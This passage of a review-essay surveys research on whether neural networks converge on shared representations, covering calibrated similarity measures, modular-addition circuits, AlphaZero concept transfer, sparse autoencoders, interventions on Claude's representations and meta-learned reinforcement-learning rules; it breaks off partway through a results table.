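In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim that different objectives lead to the same representation. They propose that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, training data and types of input differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks increasingly recover the reality that produced the data.

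One argument that different objectives lead to the same representation is that each new task or piece of data rules out some of the representations a system could use. Many representations would let a small image encoder fill in missing squares of a picture, but fewer would also let it restore lost colours, and fewer still would let it name the animal as well. Very general systems should therefore have few left to choose from. Larger networks can also compute more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be one they can all reach. If this is right, designers should have less influence on what systems learn as those systems grow.

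Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that varied in architecture, objective and training data. The models that did well across a broad set of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones differed from the strong ones and from each other. The researchers then compared vision models with language models trained only on text, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model's representation and each caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model's. The overlap between the two sets of neighbours increased roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text.

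This result is striking because the two kinds of model share neither inputs nor objectives. It is hard to see why the overlap would rise unless pictures and texts share some structure. But the overlap is small. For one typical pair, the vision encoder DINOv2 and a language model with three billion parameters, it is 0.135, so between one and two of every ten neighbours are the same in both models.

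The same experiments also provide some evidence that objectives matter. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions, has representations more similar to those of language models than purely visual models do. Training CLIP further to classify photographs reduces this similarity. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that different senses may capture different information, which could prevent representations from becoming identical. Touch, for example, can convey shape but not colour.

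### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes a statistical problem with the evidence that agreement grows with capability. More capable models are usually larger, and larger models get higher CKA scores by chance. For two codes of unrelated Gaussian noise, with d numbers per input and n inputs, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.06 for codes of 64 numbers but 0.5 for codes of 1,024 numbers. Real codes vary mainly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width.

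Depth adds to the problem because nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With networks of 24 and 32 layers, they have 768 pairs in which to find a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and find the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The calibrated score is then

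s_cal = max( (s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0 )

where s is the score with the correct captions. If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, only 0.2 is left.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and other measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs lost their trends similarly. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, but distances between neighbours did not agree. They therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. Agreement on the whole arrangement would imply this local agreement, but not the reverse.

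In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that the calibration can remove a real trend, because the best-matching layers may not be the ones with the highest chance level. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and its highest chance level is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger model reaches 0.50 at a middle layer whose chance level is also 0.10, but another, more varied layer has a chance level of 0.35. The search covers both layers, so the correction uses 0.35 and the calibrated score is only 0.23. The larger model then seems to agree less, even though its middle layer agrees more.

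To see whether this happens in practice, they followed CKA with vision models along four families of language models. The figures are rank correlations between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the correction followed the highest chance level among the layers. The trend remained only in Pythia, where the score rose faster than this level. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either at mid-depth or at the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration in every family.

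This is a good reason to doubt that global convergence has disappeared, but it doesn't establish that it remains. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically convincing. For LLaMA-1, correcting each pair of layers before looking for the best match also reversed the trend, contrary to the team's prediction. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the codes. In the BLOOMZ family at mid-depth, a simpler scaling method turned rising trends into falling ones, both for CKA (from 0.70 to −1.00) and for nearest neighbours (from 0.84 to −0.92). Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

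### Agreement on cars, but not on which car

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the Aristotelian view for a different reason. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two changes two things at once. The paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. After calibration, this score generally rose with model size, much as the nearest-neighbour score did.

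Next, You and colleagues gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. At one setting, a 20% difference in length reduced a link's weight to 0.16, and the scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Some fall was inevitable because the weights can only lower a score, but stricter weighting also flattened the rise in scores with model size, which is more informative. They conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

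The part of that conclusion about global structure is doubtful. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models share. The tree score therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour agreement again. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but there was no firm evidence that this agreement grew with model size.

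Measured agreement also depends on how near the neighbours are. In a collection of 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gave the models better alternatives by searching among 15 million pictures. The overlap for DINOv2 and the three-billion-parameter language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. In the paper's illustration, the two models now pick different but sensible neighbours for a car. The vision model finds a car in the same pose, and the language model finds a caption about a car of the same make. Allowing several valid captions for a picture also lowered the agreement. With recent language models, the reported rise in agreement as capability increases levelled off.

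When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of all pictures, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange their contents differently. Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of millions cover much shorter distances than ten out of a thousand, so at least part of the collapse in agreement is a change of scale. That is true, and a harder test naturally gives lower scores. But it doesn't justify the stronger claim that the models share a model of reality, because such models ought to agree at short distances too.

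Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection of photographs from 256 to 16,384 and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours across models. Each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, between different vision models by about 14%, and between language models that differed only in their random seed by less than 1%. So, at fine scales, networks agree more when their training has more in common, as one would expect if designers' choices still shaped the details.

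### Agreement without independence

The broad agreement between vision and language models seems real, but people may have helped produce it. Language models learn from text written mostly by people who could see and who chose which differences to name. Photographers made similar choices when they centered a dog in the frame and left out the lamp post. If a vision model and a language model both group dogs together, the reason may be that dogs form a natural kind, or that people had already sorted both the pictures and the words. CLIP's higher agreement with language models suggests that captions can produce some of this agreement.

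Shared architecture may also explain the agreement. The 17 vision models in the calibration studies were all transformers, and so were the language models. In the orbit experiments, changing a transformer's context length was enough to change which physical quantities it represented, so agreement among similar designs is weak evidence of what other designs would learn.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem" to raise a philosophical objection that would apply even with perfect data. If an internal state occurs when a dog is present, and also when a horse is present in bad light, its causes alone don't determine whether it represents dogs or something like "dogs, or horses in bad light". Similarity measures can't determine this either, because they compare only how codes vary across inputs. Two networks could match perfectly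 because they make the same confusion. For example, given the shared texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues found, two networks that both group animals by fur would agree with each other without having the concept of an animal.

On this view, a representation's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it, so researchers would have to trace what each state does inside the network. Landau and Keren accept that models may develop similar useful structures and object only to the further claim that the models are converging on reality itself. They also cite the calibration results, which are weaker support now that they are disputed, but their main argument doesn't depend on them.

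Few experiments separate these causes. Grigg and colleagues held the architecture and photographs fixed, and Conwell and colleagues varied one factor at a time. Shi and colleagues isolated the objective more strictly in a small mathematical world. One learner used the InfoNCE loss and another the spectral contrastive loss, a different formula for the same job of telling true pairs from false ones. They proved that, with enough data, both learn the same order of distances but different distances. If D is the squared distance between two inputs for the InfoNCE learner, then for the spectral learner it is

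g(D) = 2(1 − exp(−D/2t))

where t is a temperature that belongs to this world. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Nearest neighbours therefore stay the same, while CKA falls below 1. In this case the data determine who is near whom, and the designer's formula determines how far apart they are.

Learners trained with different objectives can come to agree on the order of distances between inputs, but this took an enormous amount of data. None of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all distances among eight test inputs after 268 million examples, while 94 pairs did after 17 billion. The result did not carry over to ordinary networks trained on 500,000 small images, where all 64 pairs with different losses disagreed even on nearest neighbours. It also does not explain how pretrained vision and language models differ. If these models arranged inputs the same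 way and differed only in how they scaled distances, a curve that converts one model's distances into the other's should remove most of the mismatch. Such a curve removed almost nothing beyond what a simple linear rescaling did.

Models of atoms avoid the problem of captions because they learn to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, without anyone describing it in words. The findings on these models also conflict. Shi and colleagues report that Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) found strong agreement between two such models, Orb-v3 and MACE, when each code is averaged over a whole structure. Li and Walsh (2026) found almost no overlap between the nearest neighbours of single atoms. The studies used different measures and data, so both may be right. Even complete agreement would reveal little about the effect of the objective, because both models learned to predict energies.

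## Representations that nobody specified

Similarity scores can show whether two networks have learned much the same representation, but not what that representation is or whether anyone intended it. To learn that, researchers have to work out what a single network computes. They have done this most completely for very small networks trained on very simple tasks, where they found a representation that nobody had planned but any mathematician would have recognised.

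### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because five hours after nine o'clock it is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was a separate token, so, as with the orbit transformer's bins, nothing in the input indicated their order.

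The network first memorised the training sums and failed on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. When Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart, they found that it placed the numbers on circles. The number a becomes the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/113

where k is a whole number, so that each step from one number to the next turns the point by k/113 of a full circle. The network then adds two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

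cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On the ordinary clock, nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 150 degrees. Their points are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several circles. With only one circle, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. For k = 1, it scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. This network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

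The designers did not specify circles, but they encouraged them through regularization. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, the networks never got beyond memorising. The random starting weights and the random choice of training sums must have determined the values of k, since neither the designers nor the task did. Because 113 is prime, renumbering the tokens can turn any of these circles into any other and leave every sum correct, so the task does not favour 14 over 15.

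Circles also appear in an image generator. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a model that receives its numbers as pictures and produces a picture of the answer. This model too turns the numbers into periodic features and combines them using the trigonometric identities.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment modulo 59 with two versions of the transformer, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that every token always got the same weight. Both networks learned to add perfectly and put the numbers on circles, but only the first used the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

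The other method, called the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. For 9 and 5 on the ordinary clock, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210 degrees. For 8 and 6, it is (−0.75, −0.43), also at 210 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this one line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

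The method fails for 10 and 4. They also add up to 2, but they are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. Several circles with different spacings can each handle pairs that the others get wrong.

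The Clock has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which ordinary layers that replace negative numbers with zero can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention and found that networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of real attention grew. Wider networks needed a larger share. The attention blend and the width, which a designer would normally choose for other reasons, therefore determined the algorithm, even though the data, the task and the final accuracy were the same. Nobody had designed the Pizza or described it before it was found in a trained network.

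Many networks learned neither method in a clean form. By a strict measure, only 34% of the trained one-layer transformers had circular codes, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later analysis, so the circular codes are the best understood even though they are not typical.

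*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these varied solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm. This may well be right, but it depends partly on how much detail one leaves out. Clock and Pizza networks both combine evidence from several circles, but Clock networks multiply where Pizza networks average.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

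Mathematicians have long used circles for modular arithmetic, so these networks only rediscovered a known idea. AlphaZero is a better place to look for ideas that people lack. This DeepMind program became much stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts had counterparts in its representations.

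Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without human counterparts. In any position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. Let z⁺ be the network's codes along the preferred line of play and z⁻ its codes along a worse one. The team looked for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, that satisfies

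v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every move t. Such a vector marks something that the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces. (With the inequality reversed, it marks something that the preferred line avoids.)

This produces many vectors, most of them useless, so the team filtered them in two steps. For each concept, they first collected example positions and looked for an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's moves there. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The team then checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining vector more accurately from the network's encodings of AlphaZero's games than from its encodings of human games, and dropped 27.1% of those vectors. Because AlphaZero's own network encoded both sets of games, this filter measures what is missing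 from the games people have played, not directly what is missing from their knowledge.

To test the knowledge, the team recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles built from three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles built from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

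| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and gain an advantage. Another puzzle for the same concept involves quiet manoeuvres and an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what such positions have in common.

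The researchers present the study as a proof of concept, and it has clear weaknesses. Puzzles vary in difficulty, and the players may have learned only to expect strange moves. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to test these explanations. The researchers did make the equivalent comparison with the artificial student, which improved more after training on a concept's positions than after training on random ones from AlphaZero's games. There is therefore good evidence that AlphaZero's internal representations contain useful patterns that the best human players had missed and could partly learn, but it is less clear that each vector corresponds to a single idea.

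### Unfamiliar variables for a pendulum

In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University trained networks to predict the next frames in videos of moving objects, then estimated the minimum number of variables needed for the prediction. Textbooks describe a double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another, with four variables: the angle and rotation speed of each arm. The program's estimate was about 4.7. Two of the variables it found loosely followed the angles of the arms, but the team could not match the others to any known quantity.

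When the team restarted the training, the number of variables stayed the same but the variables changed. This fits the identifiability results, and it means an unfamiliar variable may be only a mixture of familiar ones rather than the beginning of an alternative physics.

### Reasoning in two languages

Language models can also develop unplanned habits in the text they write while working out an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a simple layout. The engineers left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could find. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6%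 to 77.9%.

The reasoning also became hard to read, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single answer. For the successor model, R1, the engineers therefore added a reward equal to

words in the target language / all words

so a passage of 200 words with 30 in the wrong language would earn 0.85. They tested the effect on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. Without the extra reward, its language grew steadily more mixed as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, and the model did about as well at mathematics but slightly worse at coding. The engineers accepted this cost because people prefer text they can read.

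The mixing is only weak evidence of a new code, because both languages are human ones that the base model had learned from human text. The small drop in coding performance doesn't prove that the mixture was useful either, since any additional reward can pull training away from correct answers. But the mixing does show that the model kept to one language only while training rewarded it for doing so.

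R1-Zero also began writing "wait" and reconsidering its steps, which DeepSeek-AI presents as a strategy that nobody taught it. The word was nearly absent early in training and became common after about 8,000 steps. The engineers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both answer length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the higher limit may have contributed to the word becoming common.

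### The same picture from a disordered network

People can at least partly make sense of the codes in all of these cases. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that this is usual. They propose that gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". Fractured means that the network splits one piece of information into several disconnected parts, and so repeats the same work. Entangled means that these parts interfere with behaviour that ought to be separate. A network could have both faults and still produce the right output.

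Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing a colour for every position. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, and the program made random changes to the networks that drew them. After many generations, this produced pictures such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The researchers took the network that drew the skull and used gradient descent to train another with the same architecture to draw the same skull. The two outputs looked almost identical.

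The evolved and trained networks had very different internal representations. The evolved network had something like a plan of a skull, with symmetry built in, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with the parts of a face. This shows that a network's output doesn't determine its internal representation.

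The comparison is less convincing as evidence about gradient descent in general. The trained network had to reproduce only one picture, so nothing in its objective favoured a representation that would also work for other skulls. The evolved network descended from a long line of networks that people had selected because their pictures were interesting and varied in interesting ways, so human taste may have contributed much of its order. Many of the modular addition networks were orderly even though they were also trained by gradient descent, on thousands of sums and with weight decay. They also repeated the same computation on several circles at once, but the repetition corrected errors, so repetition is not always a fault.

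Whether large models have the problem remains open. The orbit transformer seems to be an example, since its predictions were accurate but its force laws were wrong. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) hypothesizes more generally that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data but behave differently once somebody intervenes on them. Tests that only compare outputs would miss this.

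### What probes and sparse autoencoders can find

A more basic limitation of linear probes is that someone has to choose what they look for. A probe for king safety may find that concept in AlphaZero, but it will never find a concept that has no name. The choice of examples also matters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the chess study by Schut and colleagues, cites work by Ramaswamy and others in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent conclusions about which concepts a network used. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the code, not that the network uses it.

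An orderly code can look disordered when researchers analyze it with the wrong mathematical tool. Networks can also learn modular multiplication, but their codes had seemed to need nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If researchers arrange the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remain, and they can see that the network is again adding on a circle.

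Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid choosing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the codes x of the network under study from a much longer list of numbers z, most of which have to be zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + c), x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and λ, which the engineer sets, determines how heavily the loss penalises nonzero numbers. Each entry of z corresponds to one column of D, which is a direction in the original code. Researchers call these entries features and look at the texts that activate them. One feature might respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to legal language.

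The list of features changes with the random seed, though it shouldn't. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random seeds. Each list had about 131,000 entries, and only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. The penalty in the formula above gave more stable results than TopK, a popular alternative that keeps a fixed number of the largest entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the code, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

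The size of a sparse autoencoder also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder, so its list had been incomplete. But a larger list doesn't simply add what was missing. When they trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions that the first had found, many features split into more general ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, became "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither size gives the basic units, so the analyst has to pick a size that suits the purpose.

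The design of an autoencoder also builds in an assumption about the geometry of concepts, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) shows that this assumption differs by type. ReLU autoencoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while TopK autoencoders suit concepts that differ in direction and all need about the same number of dimensions. An autoencoder may miss concepts that are arranged differently. The circle of numbers is harder to capture because it is not a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes capturing such a shape either with a small group of directions that together span it or with a set of landmark points spread along it. Both can be accurate, but an analyst reading the features would get two different accounts of what the network represents.

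### Changing the code and checking the output

An intervention avoids one of these weaknesses. Researchers alter part of a representation while the network is running and check whether the output changes as they predicted. This shows whether the network uses that part, which a probe cannot show. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from their network's output scores, its predictions became clearly worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

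The intervention still tests only the explanations the researcher thought of. A Pizza network also depends on a few circles, so removing frequencies would damage it in much the same way as a Clock network. To tell the two methods apart, Zhong and colleagues had to find where the methods' predictions differ. The score of the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in each circle's scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

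In July 2026, a team at Anthropic applied interventions to a large commercial language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with a tool that they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the code h affects the model's final code, both at once and later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts:

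J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying a code by J and then by the model's output weights scores every token by how strongly that code pushes the model toward producing it at some point. When the team told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the lens at middle layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word was in the text.

In another test, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When the team swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby and left the rest of the representation unchanged, Claude answered "rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's top five candidates 88% of the time.

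The team split each concept's code into the part that the lens directions could express and the remainder, to test whether any direction associated with the concept would have worked as well. The first part made up only 6 to 7% of the code's variation, but exchanging it succeeded in 59% of cases. Exchanging the remainder succeeded in 5% of cases, and in none when the team stopped the concept from re-entering the first part at later layers. According to Anthropic, a model without access to this "J-space" still converses normally but loses its higher-order abilities.

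Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience, a theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. They don't claim that Claude has the brain's full architecture, since a transformer has no equivalent of the brain's recurrent loops. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, though they were in contact with the team, which changed its report partly in response to their queries. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example with an open model.

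Nothing in a transformer's design reserves a small part of a concept's representation for reporting; training produced that division. This matters more than the comparison with the brain to the question of who chose the representation. The lens was bound to find a link with speech because it selects directions by their effect on words, but that method did not guarantee that the rest of the representation would turn out to have almost no effect on what the model reports.

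In its basic form, however, the lens has one direction for each token in the model's fixed vocabulary. It therefore has difficulty detecting concepts that take several tokens to express, and it may completely miss those that have no name in any language. The J-space also accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's codes. If Claude has ideas as unfamiliar as the ones Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero, they could well be in the rest.

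## Learned learning rules, learned rewards and unintended goals

Roitblat counts both the feedback and the rule that turns it into parameter changes among the things people contribute to reinforcement learning. Researchers have had machines work out the rule and, in some experiments, part of the feedback. In all of these experiments, people judged what the machine produced by a further score kept outside the learner.

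### Two levels of optimization

The usual design is two-level optimization. An inner learner adjusts its parameters θ by gradient descent, but on an objective L_η whose shape depends on adjustable numbers η (here no longer the step size). After N steps its parameters are θ_N(η). An outer loop scores the trained learner on the outer criterion F and looks for the η that gives the best average score over different environments and starting parameters:

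η* = arg max_η E[F(θ_N(η))]

Suppose the learner has a single parameter θ that starts at 0, and the outer criterion is F = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. Let the learned objective be L_η = (θ − η)², which pulls θ towards η. With a step size of 0.25, each gradient step moves θ halfway to η. If the learner gets only one step, it ends at η/2, so the best η is 6. With two steps it ends at 3η/4, so the best η is 4. With many steps the best η is practically 3. The best objective for the learner is therefore not, in general, a copy of the outer criterion, because it also has to make up for the learner's limitations.

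The outer loop can find the 6 by gradient descent too. In the one-step case, the derivative of F with respect to η is 3 − η/2, which is positive until η reaches 6. This is a meta-gradient, the effect of a small change in the objective on the score of a learner that has already followed it. (Since exactly one η is best here, the machine only computes it, as with the least-squares line. A learned objective with millions of parameters leaves more open.)

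### Thirty numbers without a meaning

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on a value function, an estimate of future reward. They usually improve it by bootstrapping, which means correcting the estimate for one moment using the estimate for the next. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a machine could discover something similar by itself.

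Their agents put out action probabilities π and a vector y of 30 numbers to which nobody had assigned a meaning. A second network, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), read the rewards, the probabilities of the actions taken and the agent's own vectors. It then put out π̂, which set how far to raise or lower the probability of an action, and ŷ, a target for the 30 numbers:

Δθ ∝ π̂ ∇ log π(a|s) − α_y ∇ D_KL(y ‖ ŷ)

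D_KL measures how far y is from its target, and α_y sets how much this distance counts. LPG never received the screen image or the names of the actions, so the same rule could train agents in quite different games. The 30 numbers in y could not affect behaviour until LPG had found a way to use them.

The outer loop trained LPG on small grid worlds and chains of states with delayed rewards. LPG learned to outperform A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, on most of them. A variant that was given an ordinary value function, and only had to learn how to use it, did much worse than LPG. On a map of a grid world, some of the 30 numbers were large near the rewards and spread from there to neighbouring squares, much as true values do. LPG had in effect rediscovered value functions and bootstrapping. LPG also transferred to several Atari games, although it had never trained on one.

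### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind scaled this up in DiscoRL, which they published in *Nature*. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Each agent puts out action probabilities and, besides, vectors of predictions with no preset meaning. One vector depends only on the situation, and another depends on the action as well.
2. A meta-network reads the agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions and produces a target for each output. The agent's loss is its distance from these targets. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so the first learning rule is arbitrary.
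3. A large population of agents learns under the same meta-network, each in its own game.
4. The program estimates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' scores. To do this, it differentiates through the agents' own learning steps. It averages these meta-gradients over the population, adjusts the meta-network and repeats.
5. At the end the meta-network is frozen, and new agents learn from scratch under it.

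The first rule, Disco57, was learned on 57 Atari games. The *Nature* article reports a score of 13.86 on those games, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. No existing rule had scored higher. But the outer loop had selected Disco57 for its performance on these games, so its results on other games are better evidence of how well it works. It outperformed all published methods on ProcGen, a set of sixteen games with randomly generated levels, and on the dungeon game NetHack it would have come third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 entrants. A second rule, Disco103, was learned on 103 games and performed better still. In general, the rules improved as the team added more games and more varied ones.

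The predictions partly went beyond the familiar value function. Oh and colleagues found that they carried information about large rewards some way in the future and about the future entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how random its choice of actions will be. No one had specified that the system should predict entropy, though a learning rule might plausibly use such a prediction.

This moves the rule for changing the parameters from the human side of Roitblat's list to the machine's. The feedback stays on the human side, because the game's score remains the outer criterion. The designers also kept some theory. Agents still predict ordinary action values alongside the unnamed vectors, and the meta-network can only express rules that turn a stretch of experience into targets. However long the search runs, it cannot find a way of learning that doesn't fit this form.

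### Testing the discovered rule elsewhere

After DeepMind released Disco103, Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined the internal memory that the rule keeps throughout an agent's training. On Catch, a simple game of catching falling objects, agents learned well when Luo multiplied every reward by any factor from 0.001 to 1,000. When the memory was reset to zero after every update, they learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000. The rule had therefore learned to use its memory to handle very small rewards.

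Disco103 also seemed to recover much better than DQN, a human-designed algorithm from the 2010s, when Luo swapped the effects of the actions halfway through training. The advantage disappeared once both had equally large stores of past experience to learn from, and DQN was slightly ahead. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested the rule in games with partners that were also learning, a situation that wasn't part of its discovery. The rule behaved differently from a standard multi-agent method, and retuning it in a sweep of 432 runs didn't remove the difference.

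The games take more human work than any other part of the outer criterion. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to replace them with random neural networks. In each artificial game, one random network determines how a state of 32 numbers changes after each of four actions, and two more determine the reward. He followed DiscoRL's procedure on sixteen such games, with far less computing power, and then tested the resulting rule on six games designed by people. The table gives final scores, each averaged over five agents. "Untrained" is the same rule before any discovery.

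| Game | Untrained | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
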